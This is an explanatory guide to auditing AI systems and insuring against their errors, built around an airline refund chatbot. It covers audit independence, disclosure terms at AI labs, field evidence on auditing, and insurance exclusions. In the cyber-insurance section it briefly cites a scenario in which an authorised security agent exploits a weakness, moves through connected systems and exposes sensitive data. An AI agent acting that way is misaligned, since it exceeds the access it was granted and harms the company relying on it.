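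Independence is harder to arrange, because the audited company usually pays. The paper recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's staff who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is understandable in a company with valuable secrets, but an airline's audit report would be less credible if the airline chose the auditor's staff.

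Even well-funded companies have not solved the payment problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government money would be better but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer, with the largest deployment of its coding tool. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Working unpaid removes one conflict of interest, but few auditors can afford to do it.

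Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, arguing that philanthropic money is too unpredictable and scarce to support the field. A shared fund would make an assessor's next contract depend less on a favourable report, though the companies, as its funders, might still influence how it spent the money.

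No such fund exists for airlines, so the airline will have to pay. It can reduce the pressure on the auditor by having its board choose the audit firm, paying a fixed fee whatever the result, and agreeing not to buy other services from it. Judging how far such rules keep auditors honest requires evidence from older kinds of auditing.

### When to audit again

Before the update, the airline's auditor might find no errors in 3,000 conversations and correctly report an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate. That bound doesn't apply to the new version, whose true rate is 0.4%, because the sample came from the old one. The old result could help predict the new rate only if the update left refund answers unchanged, which the auditor could not test in advance.

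The findings on the management system may be more likely to hold after an update. If the auditor found that staff reliably retest the assistant after each change, that is some reason to trust the new version. To establish this, the auditor has to check the records of past updates to confirm that the retests took place.

A finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically once a condition fails. For example, a report on the airline's assistant could state that the error rate applies only to one named model version, one set of instructions and the fare rules of 1 October. If any of these changed, the airline would have to stop quoting the error rate.

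The paper also recommends different schedules for different subjects: occasional deep reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, new reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. The monitoring is the company's own daily work. For the airline, at least these events should trigger new outside tests:

- The provider or vendor changes the model, even if it describes the change as minor.
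- The vendor rewrites the assistant's instructions, or changes its search function or safety filters.
- The airline changes its refund rules or the documents that the assistant draws on.
- The assistant gains a new power, such as issuing refunds itself, or starts to serve a new country or language.
- Customers begin to use it differently, for example after a strike that cancels hundreds of flights.
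- Staff discover a serious error, in which case the auditor should also check that the repair works.

A full audit after each of these changes would be slow and expensive. For most changes, it's enough to rerun a fixed set of questions on the new version before customers see it. The auditor can write the questions, keep some secret so that nobody can tune the assistant to them, and check the marking. A new power, such as issuing refunds, needs further testing because the old questions won't cover it. The assistant may explain the refund rules perfectly but still pay the wrong person.

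Tests at fixed intervals, such as AIUC-1's quarterly ones, are still useful because a company may not notice every change. The provider may alter a model without telling the vendor, or the vendor may not tell the company. But scheduled tests can't replace tests triggered by a change, because if the vendor installs an update the day after a quarterly test, almost three months can pass before the next one.

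### Who sees the report

A company may have good reasons to keep parts of an audit report private. The airline's report could contain customers' messages, the vendor's instructions, or a weakness that a fraudster could exploit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report, while outsiders get a summary or redacted version. Either version should state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. The company may correct factual errors before publication, but it should not influence the conclusions.

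The agreements with embedded evaluators show how much an audit depends on its exact terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only the internal report itself, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, though it redacted nothing.

Under the October agreement, Anthropic gave up the veto. According to Сизов, the company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on the redactions, including whether it finds them justified.

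METR published the results in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

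So METR's evaluators saw more under the newer terms, but readers could check less of the evidence behind their conclusions. An evaluator with deep access finds more that the company wants to keep secret. Readers then have to rely on METR's judgement, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's alone. METR can at least disclose the redactions, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

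OpenAI's terms also bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from careless remarks by its staff, but it also gives the company some control over what the public learns from them.

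The airline should send the full report to its board and to whoever has the authority to switch the assistant off. An insurer may ask for it too. Customers can learn almost nothing from a badge alone, so if the airline wants to advertise the audit, it should also publish the version tested, the dates, the number of conversations, the errors found, and anything the auditor asked for and didn't get.

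The airline should also assume that claimants may obtain the full report through a court, so it should assign someone to deal with each finding by a set date. If the auditor reports in October that nobody retests the assistant after updates, and the airline has done nothing by December, 6,000 customers can use the report as evidence that the airline was careless.

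## Judging an audit and whether audits reduce harm

An audit can reduce harm only if the auditor reports accurately and someone acts on the report. The airline's auditor might mark doubtful answers as correct to keep the airline as a client, or report every error to managers who do nothing. Researchers have tested both steps in a field experiment, though the audits were of polluting factories, not chatbots.

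### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting industrial plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that everyone involved considered the audit results unreliable.

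The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200, much less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

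The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed the rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly twice the ordinary price and enough to cover the work.
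- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones under both systems.

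Under the ordinary system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 56% within it. So 29% of the readings were false passes. The auditors also tended to choose figures that would not attract attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

The new rules reduced false passes by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Better auditors don't seem to explain the drop, because firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants they hadn't been able to choose.

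The plants under the new rules then polluted less than the others. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

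This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.14 or 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. Water pollution fell clearly, but the fall in air pollution could be due to chance. So could the increase in the share of readings within the legal limit, which was less than three percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which polluted less but still exceeded the limit. These plants also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for the worst readings.

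### What carries over to AI audits

An AI auditor chosen and paid by its client has the same motive to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. The experiment also suggests that an auditor's reputation is a poor guide to whether a particular audit is accurate, because the same firm could be lenient with one client and accurate with another in the same season. The airline should therefore check who chose the auditor, who paid and who reviewed the work.

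It's harder to say which part of the reform to copy. The researchers introduced the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. They doubt that some parts would work alone. A central pool, for example, does little good if plants can still shop for a lenient auditor. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when a bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. But this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. An airline whose board picks the auditor and pays a fixed fee has adopted a milder version of two parts of the package, and the experiment does not show that this would be enough.

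The spot checks are the easiest part to copy, and they may work better for chatbots than for plant emissions. A second reviewer can mark the same conversation logs the auditor marked, while a plant's emissions can change between two visits.

Suppose an auditor marks 3,000 conversations as correct although 12 contain wrong refund advice. If a second reviewer checks a random fifth of them, the sample has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8^12) of including at least one of the 12. If the auditor had caught six of the errors, the chance of finding a missed one would fall to 74%. Checking all of the roughly 150 conversations about refunds would be better, because it takes a quarter of the work and covers all 12. The airline should announce the second review beforehand, since auditors in Gujarat knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

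The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator received every audit and had the power to act on it. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. No regulator routinely receives audits of an airline's refund assistant, so the pressure has to come from the board, from customers who might use the report in court, or perhaps from an insurer that would have to pay for errors the auditor missed.

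However, a plant's managers probably know that they are polluting and save money by doing so, whereas the airline doesn't know that its assistant is giving wrong advice and gains little from it. An accurate report might therefore make the airline act even without a threat of punishment. The experiment can't confirm this, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

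### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The law would apply to the airline if it used such a tool to screen applicants in the city.

The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so this tool just passes.

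Now suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex. The auditor may leave them out of the calculation, but they could change the result considerably.

| The 20 other applicants | Women who advance | Selection rate for women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, none advances | 40 of 120 | 33% | 0.67 |
| All women, all advance | 60 of 120 | 50% | 1.00 |

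In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues applied this method to the published audits. They spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites and found 116 audits in 44 reports, dated up to early November 2024. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, the applicants missing these data far outnumbered those included. In the worst case, which the researchers accept is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

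The same problem can arise in an audit of the airline's assistant. Suppose an auditor samples 3,000 conversations, leaves out 100 because the fare rule was unclear, and finds no errors in the other 2,900. If all 100 answers were wrong, the error rate in the sample would be 3.3%, or about 33,000 wrong answers a month. The assistant may also be most likely to make mistakes when the rule is unclear.

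The source of the data was another weakness. The law allows auditors to use "test data" if there aren't enough records of real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. Some of these auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores show nothing about how the tool treats real people.

Even real records may come from other companies. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that audits published by several large companies, all covering tools from the vendor HireVue, had many identical results. Pooling might explain this, but readers couldn't tell. Similarly, a vendor might show the airline an accuracy figure measured at hotels and retailers whose refund rules don't apply to air fares.

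Local Law 144 does not require a tool to pass its audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The law allowed employers to publish those results and keep using the tools, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. One auditor did issue pass marks, however, including for tools with no demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

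The city also did little to check the audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

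DLA Piper adds that the department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement too.

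Local Law 144 therefore lacked the two things that probably mattered most in Gujarat, since nobody systematically repeated the auditors' measurements and employers had little reason to fear a bad result. Its main achievement was making audit results public, which let outsiders find these weaknesses.

### The allegations against Delve

Companies rarely publish their security audits in full. A business customer usually sees only its own vendor's report, so it can't tell whether the auditor wrote the same thing about other companies.

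In March 2026, an anonymous client of the American start-up Delve accused it of exploiting this. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security reports, especially SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on their security controls. Delve's clients include AI companies, and an airline that asks its vendor for evidence of good practice may well receive a SOC 2 report, even though these reports don't assess AI accuracy.

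In *Delve*, the client DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company supplied fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and produced identical reports for all its clients. DeepDelver's employer allegedly received ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public web page that listed the employer's security measures before the employer had done any work. During the sales call, the company cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test included.

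WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* states that 493 of 494 reports in a leaked collection were nearly identical, and that 259 of them contained the same typing error. WeMoral has an interest in such stories because it sells software for whistleblowers, and its figures come from DeepDelver.

Delve denies the allegations. Its founders called them "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said they relied on fabricated claims and on screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve also says independent auditors, not Delve, are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly fake evidence was standard templates.

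Delve did, however, offer clients free new audits and drop audit firms it considered substandard, and one of its founders admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short", according to the Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news digest. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

The dispute has also reached the courts. In March 2026, attackers took personal data from Mercor, an AI recruiting company, reportedly through a weakness connected with the open-source software LiteLLM. Hausfeld, a law firm that is suing Mercor, puts the amount at about four terabytes in *Mercor Data Breach*. A lawsuit over the breach also names Delve, because LiteLLM's maker had used Delve for its security compliance. According to WeMoral, a class action against Delve was filed in a federal court in California on 21 April 2026. A complaint presents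 only one side's case, so these filings don't establish that the reports were false or that they contributed to the breach.

Some repetition between audit reports is normal, because auditors apply the same criteria to many companies. But companies face different risks, so the auditor's risk assessments and tests should differ. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from May 2026 for accountants who review other firms' work, and does not mention Delve. If a firm's reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because it ignored each client's risks, its work breaches professional standards.

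Reviewers often can't detect this from a single file. The guidance suggests that when they see signs of elevated risk, they select several audits, often about five, by different partners in the firm, and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. They should also ask whether the firm could reasonably have done the work in the time it took. Before hiring an auditor, the airline can similarly ask for two or three redacted reports on other clients. If the passages about risk are interchangeable, the auditor probably hasn't thought much about any of the clients.

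IANS Research warns that if a certificate is flawed, the companies that relied on it may bear the liability. The airline would face this risk if its vendor's report were worthless.

### Whether audits change AI products

In the best-known case of an audit followed by changes to AI products, the companies had not commissioned the audit. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female, and they named the companies when they published the results. The error rates were between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men.

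Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21% to about 2% at Microsoft, from 35% to 4% at Face++, and from 35% to 17% at IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31% and 23%.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that the audit made a difference, but doesn't prove it. Nobody chose at random which companies to audit, and the three audited companies might have been about to improve anyway. They also knew what kind of test to prepare for. These audits put public pressure on companies, which a confidential report to the airline's management would not do.

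New York's audits should be a good source of newer evidence because employers have to repeat them every year, but the reports are hard to compare. Gerchick and colleagues found reports for both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases. Without version numbers or similar details, they could rarely tell whether a different result reflected a change in the tool or only in the data. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. If auditors had recorded each tool's version, researchers could have begun to find out whether the law made hiring software fairer.

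None of these studies measures harm to customers. Duflo and colleagues measured pollution but not how many people fell ill, and Raji and Buolamwini counted misclassified faces but not how the errors affected people. Gerchick and colleagues examined the audit reports without testing whether rejected applicants would have got the job with a fairer tool. To learn whether audits protect customers who use a company's chatbot, researchers would have to compare customers' losses at similar companies with and without audits, preferably choosing at random which companies to audit.

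The airline can at least measure whether an audit changed its own assistant. If an auditor tests a new random sample of 300 refund conversations after the repair and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, or 500 wrong answers a month, compared with 4,000 before. The airline can then count complaints and corrected refunds over the following months to see whether customers are losing less money.

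### Warning signs in an audit report

Any of these signs may have an innocent explanation, but the airline should ask for it before relying on the report.

- The report doesn't identify the version of the assistant, the instructions it ran on and the dates of the tests.
- It gives a percentage without the number of conversations behind it. "100% accurate" could describe 30 conversations or 30,000.
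- The auditor left out unclear or incomplete cases. The airline should ask how many there were, and recalculate the result as if all of them were errors.
- The vendor selected the conversations, or the auditor used invented data without explaining how they resemble real customers' questions.
- The results combine several companies' data, and the report doesn't give a separate figure for the airline.
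- The results are always just good enough to pass. In Gujarat, this pattern was a sign of invented readings.
- The section on risks would fit any business. A report on the airline's assistant should discuss fares and refunds, and it certainly shouldn't contain another client's name.
- The auditor worked implausibly fast or cheaply. At two minutes per conversation, it takes 100 hours to mark 3,000 of them, so a fee of $2,000 would come to $20 an hour before any other work.
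- The vendor, or a company that sells compliance software, drafted the auditor's conclusions or chose the tests.
- The auditor can't name any occasion on which a client failed.
- The conclusion is broader than the tests. An auditor who tested refund questions in English can't conclude that the assistant is "reliable" or "free of bias".
- The report doesn't say what the auditor asked for and didn't receive.
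- Last year's findings appear again, and nobody at the company has the job of fixing them.

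## Checking existing policies and buying AI cover

Even a company with an honest and thorough audit may have to compensate customers for an AI error. Before buying insurance for this, it should check what its current policies cover. It may already have some cover for AI errors, or may have lost some at its last renewal without noticing.

### Which existing policies might pay

Large companies usually hold several liability policies, many of which don't mention AI. The table applies the common types to the airline.

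| Policy | AI loss it might cover | Would it cover the wrong refund advice? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | The assistant gives a passenger dangerous advice, and the passenger is injured | Probably not, because customers lost only money |
| Professional liability | The assistant gives customers wrong advice that costs them money | Possibly, if customer service is among the services it covers |
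| Technology errors and omissions | A technology product fails and costs its users money | Possibly, but the vendor is more likely to hold this policy than the airline |
| Cyber | The assistant reveals passengers' personal data | Probably not, because there was no breach or outage |
| Directors' and officers' | Shareholders sue managers for exaggerating what the company's AI can do | No, but it might cover a later lawsuit over poor oversight |
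| Employment practices | Hiring software discriminates against applicants | No |

General liability insurance covers injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Businesses often expect it to cover claims from the public, but it was unlikely to cover the refund error even before insurers began to exclude AI.

Professional liability insurance (also called errors and omissions, or E&O) is a better fit because it covers financial losses from careless service. But many of these policies cover only the services they list, and the airline's might list maintenance work for other carriers but not customer service. The insurer could also argue that refunding part of a fare the airline should not have kept doesn't count as damages. Both points are much easier to settle at renewal than after an error.

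If a policy covers AI losses without mentioning AI, the cover is "silent". In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports that Trout and colleagues found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, so it benefits if companies distrust their existing policies. But Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, notes that the research institute RAND also reported in September that most insurers were silent on AI.

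Silent cover can favour the policyholder, because courts often interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. But insurers can use old wording to contest AI claims. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, client advice from the American law firm Shumaker, describes arguments an insurer may make, such as that the harm was not an accident because the company deployed the AI on purpose, or that a cyber policy covers security incidents but not wrong answers.

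Sometimes several policies could apply, and the insurers disagree about which one should pay. The insurer Chubb warns of such disputes on its website. Another insurer, AXA XL, published four AI loss scenarios in September, including a defective output that harms a third party. It said each scenario involves different policies but, as Hinton points out, did not say which.

### The standard exclusions

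Insurers have dealt with silent cover before. In 2017, the NotPetya malware caused losses that companies claimed under policies written without cyberattacks in mind. Insurers then began to state whether such policies covered cyber losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as following a similar course.

The best-known AI exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard forms for American insurers. (It shares its initials with the International Organization for Standardization, but the two are unrelated.) In January 2026 it introduced three optional forms:

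- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so the policy might still cover a passenger who was hurt after following the assistant's advice.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

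Big "I", an American association of insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that the forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". The airline's assistant clearly fits this definition. Software that only forecasts ticket sales may not, although an insurer could argue that a forecast is a response.

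The words "arising out of" make the exclusion broader than a business might expect. Shumaker explains that AI need not be the only cause of the loss, so the dispute may be about whether AI was connected closely enough to the loss. Suppose the assistant directs a passenger to a staircase, who slips there because a cleaner left the floor wet. The airline would blame the wet floor, but the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the assistant's directions.

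### The Berkley exclusion

In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', E&O and fiduciary liability policies. It threatens the airline more than Verisk's forms do because an E&O policy is the most likely to cover the refund error.

National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the full wording. The exclusion applies to claims that stem from the "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, even if the use is only alleged. One clause expressly excludes claims over promises and representations "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent". If the airline's E&O policy contained this exclusion, the airline could expect no payment for the wrong refund advice.

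The exclusion also applies if the company didn't use AI itself but failed to notice that someone else had used it to create content, for example if a fraudster sends the airline an AI-forged medical certificate. Other clauses exclude claims over inadequate AI training for staff, statements about the company's AI plans, and breaches of AI laws.

Berkley's definition of AI is broader than Verisk's. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, as well as content. That would include software that ranks job applicants and probably email spam filters. In the article, lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth say they expect disputes over how to interpret the definition.

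Other insurers have their own versions. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an actual policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured company's use of generative AI, as well as the cost of defending them. The firm stresses that companies can negotiate such wording. Shumaker suggests asking the insurer to make exceptions where AI was merely a tool or where something else contributed to the loss, and to keep paying defence costs. The airline should at least ask its E&O insurer to delete any clause about chatbots.

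### How far the exclusions have spread

The 2,369 exclusion records that Rosanes reported in August are regulatory filings, not policies. American insurers often have to file a new form with state regulators before using it. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer may use only for certain customers or not at all.

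The same article reports that the data company Insuraviews analysed over 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the filings on generative AI. Regulators had rejected fewer than 1%, for reasons such as overly broad wording or a missing definition of generative AI.

About 40% of the generative-AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after another policy has reached its limit. A company could therefore have AI cover in its first $5 million of insurance and none above that.

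There is less evidence about how often insurers use the exclusions. The broker Gallagher reports in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on general liability policies. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, wrote in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company plans to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, so it has an interest in the subject. None of these reports gives the share of policies with an exclusion.

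The airline therefore has to read its own policies, including the excess layers. It can search for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "algorithm", "automated" and "chatbot", and read the definitions of any terms it finds. It should compare the form numbers and edition dates with last year's. For example, the last four digits of "CG 40 47 01 26" are the edition date, January 2026.

A search for these words won't find every restriction on cover. The law firm Fenwick warns of "quiet" erosion of cover, in which insurers rely on existing limitations, revised forms or narrower interpretations instead of a visible AI exclusion. The airline should ask its insurer to explain any change in the definitions of "professional services", "claim" or "damages", even if the new wording doesn't mention AI.

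### Cyber policies and AI agents

Cyber insurers, by contrast, were generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report based partly on interviews with executives (Carrier Management, 2026). But clearer wording may not solve the problem that AI agents can do damage without an attacker.

Cyber policies often require a specific event, such as a "security failure" or "unauthorized access". Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to find and repair security weaknesses. The agent exploits one, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has suffered a data breach, but nobody broke in, and the agent had permission to be there at the start.

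Whether an existing policy covers an AI agent's error may depend on the kind of harm. If the agent causes a recognised cyber event, such as a data breach or network outage, existing cover may still apply. The insurer QBE told Reuters that its cyber policies still cover such losses. If the agent makes a bad decision within its authority, an insurer may say this isn't a cyber loss.

Suppose the airline later lets its assistant issue refunds, and the assistant sends $200,000 to the wrong customers. The assistant's access was authorised, so a policy that requires unauthorised access may pay nothing. A liability policy wouldn't cover the loss because it is the airline's own. The airline would need first-party cover that expressly includes mistakes by its own AI.

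Carrier Management also reports that some insurers are discussing targeted exclusions. One would apply when the failure of a single model or platform causes losses at many companies. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision.

A cyber policy that mentions AI doesn't necessarily cover the company's own AI. Beazley, for example, has confirmed AI wording in its cyber and technology E&O policies, but Hinton describes the wording as addressing AI-driven attacks. Such wording would help if criminals used AI against the airline, but not necessarily if the airline's assistant misled customers.

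### Affirmative cover

A company can close a gap in its cover by buying affirmative cover, which expressly includes certain AI losses. It can add this through an endorsement, which amends an existing policy, or buy a standalone policy. A third option is a performance warranty, in which the seller promises that an AI system will reach a stated level of performance and an insurer backs the promise.

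Leung and colleagues compared 14 affirmative products and endorsements by the risks that insurers publicly emphasise. Contracts are rarely published, so they relied mostly on public materials, including advertising. They treat their results as an upper limit on the cover available because the actual policy wording may be narrower. The table combines their findings with insurers' descriptions and press reports.

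| Seller | Product | Emphasis | Conditions or restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Standalone liability policy and performance warranties | AI errors, including invented answers | Assessments of the model's quality |
| Testudo | Standalone claims-made policy | Harm to third parties from generative AI | For companies that use generative AI, not those that develop or sell it |
| Munich Re | Performance warranty, aiSure | Models that perform worse than promised, including after gradual decline | For AI developers and companies that use AI internally |
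| AIUC | Policies for AI agents | Failures of agents | Linked to its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Coalition | Endorsement | Deepfakes, meaning realistic AI imitations of people | Does not address a model's gradual decline |

Testudo's policy seems closest to the airline's needs. Before the policy launched, Big "I" described it as covering third parties' financial losses from negligent errors and misstatements in AI outputs. But Testudo did not plan to insure developers that modify general-purpose models to create a specific application. If the airline had built its own assistant that way, it would need to ask whether it counted as a developer.

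Armilla requires more testing. Its cover depends on ongoing assessments of model quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Armilla says in *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) that it issues performance warranties only after a successful evaluation. Fortune (2025) describes AIUC's plan to offer a standard, audits and insurance together. The airline could then get all three from one company, but AIUC would earn money from insuring companies that meet a standard it wrote itself.

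Standalone policies have limits ranging from $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Yearly premiums run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. A $2 million policy could not cover the full $3.6 million that the airline's customers lost, even with no retention.

In the United States, it also matters whether the insurer is "admitted", meaning licensed in the customer's state. If an admitted insurer fails, a state guarantee fund may pay its claims up to a limit. A company that buys from a non-admitted insurer usually lacks this protection, so it should check the insurer's financial strength. Rosanes reported in August that no admitted product was available to replace the cover that exclusions remove.

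### How a performance warranty could fail to pay

The value of a warranty depends on exactly what it measures. Suppose the vendor guarantees that 99.5% of the assistant's answers will be correct. After the faulty update, 0.4% of all conversations contain wrong refund advice. If the assistant makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 99.6%, so the warranty pays nothing.

If refunds come up in 5% of conversations, accuracy on that subject is only 92%, so a separate 99.5% guarantee for refund advice would apply. The airline should ask for guarantees on the subjects where mistakes cost customers the most. The contract should also state who measures accuracy, how often, and on which conversations.

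A warranty might refund only the vendor's fees, which at $20,000 a month would be $30,000 for the 45 days. The airline would then need a liability policy to cover nearly all its customers' losses.

### When the fault lies in the underlying model

The airline's error followed a model update, so it could fall under an exclusion for failures at the model provider. Insurers have a strong reason to want this exclusion, because one fault in a model used by thousands of their policyholders could lead to claims from all of them at once (accumulation risk). Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, has argued that insurers may be able to absorb one company's very large AI loss but can't readily price a provider's mistake that affects many companies.

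Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers because they consider this accumulation risk currently uninsurable. Their advice doesn't show how many policies contain such an exclusion, but it gives buyers good reason to look for one.

If the exclusion applied only when the provider's service was unavailable, wrong answers from a working model could still be covered, but if it applied to any fault in the provider's model, the insurer might refuse to pay for the refund error, even though the airline could have caught it with a simple retest. The cause may also be hard to establish, because the model, the vendor's instructions and the airline's documents can each contribute to a wrong answer.

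The airline should try to limit the exclusion to failures that affect many companies at once, and keep cover for mistakes in how it or its vendor set up and tested the assistant. If the insurer refuses, the airline could ask for a sub-limit, which would provide some cover while capping the insurer's loss from a widespread fault.

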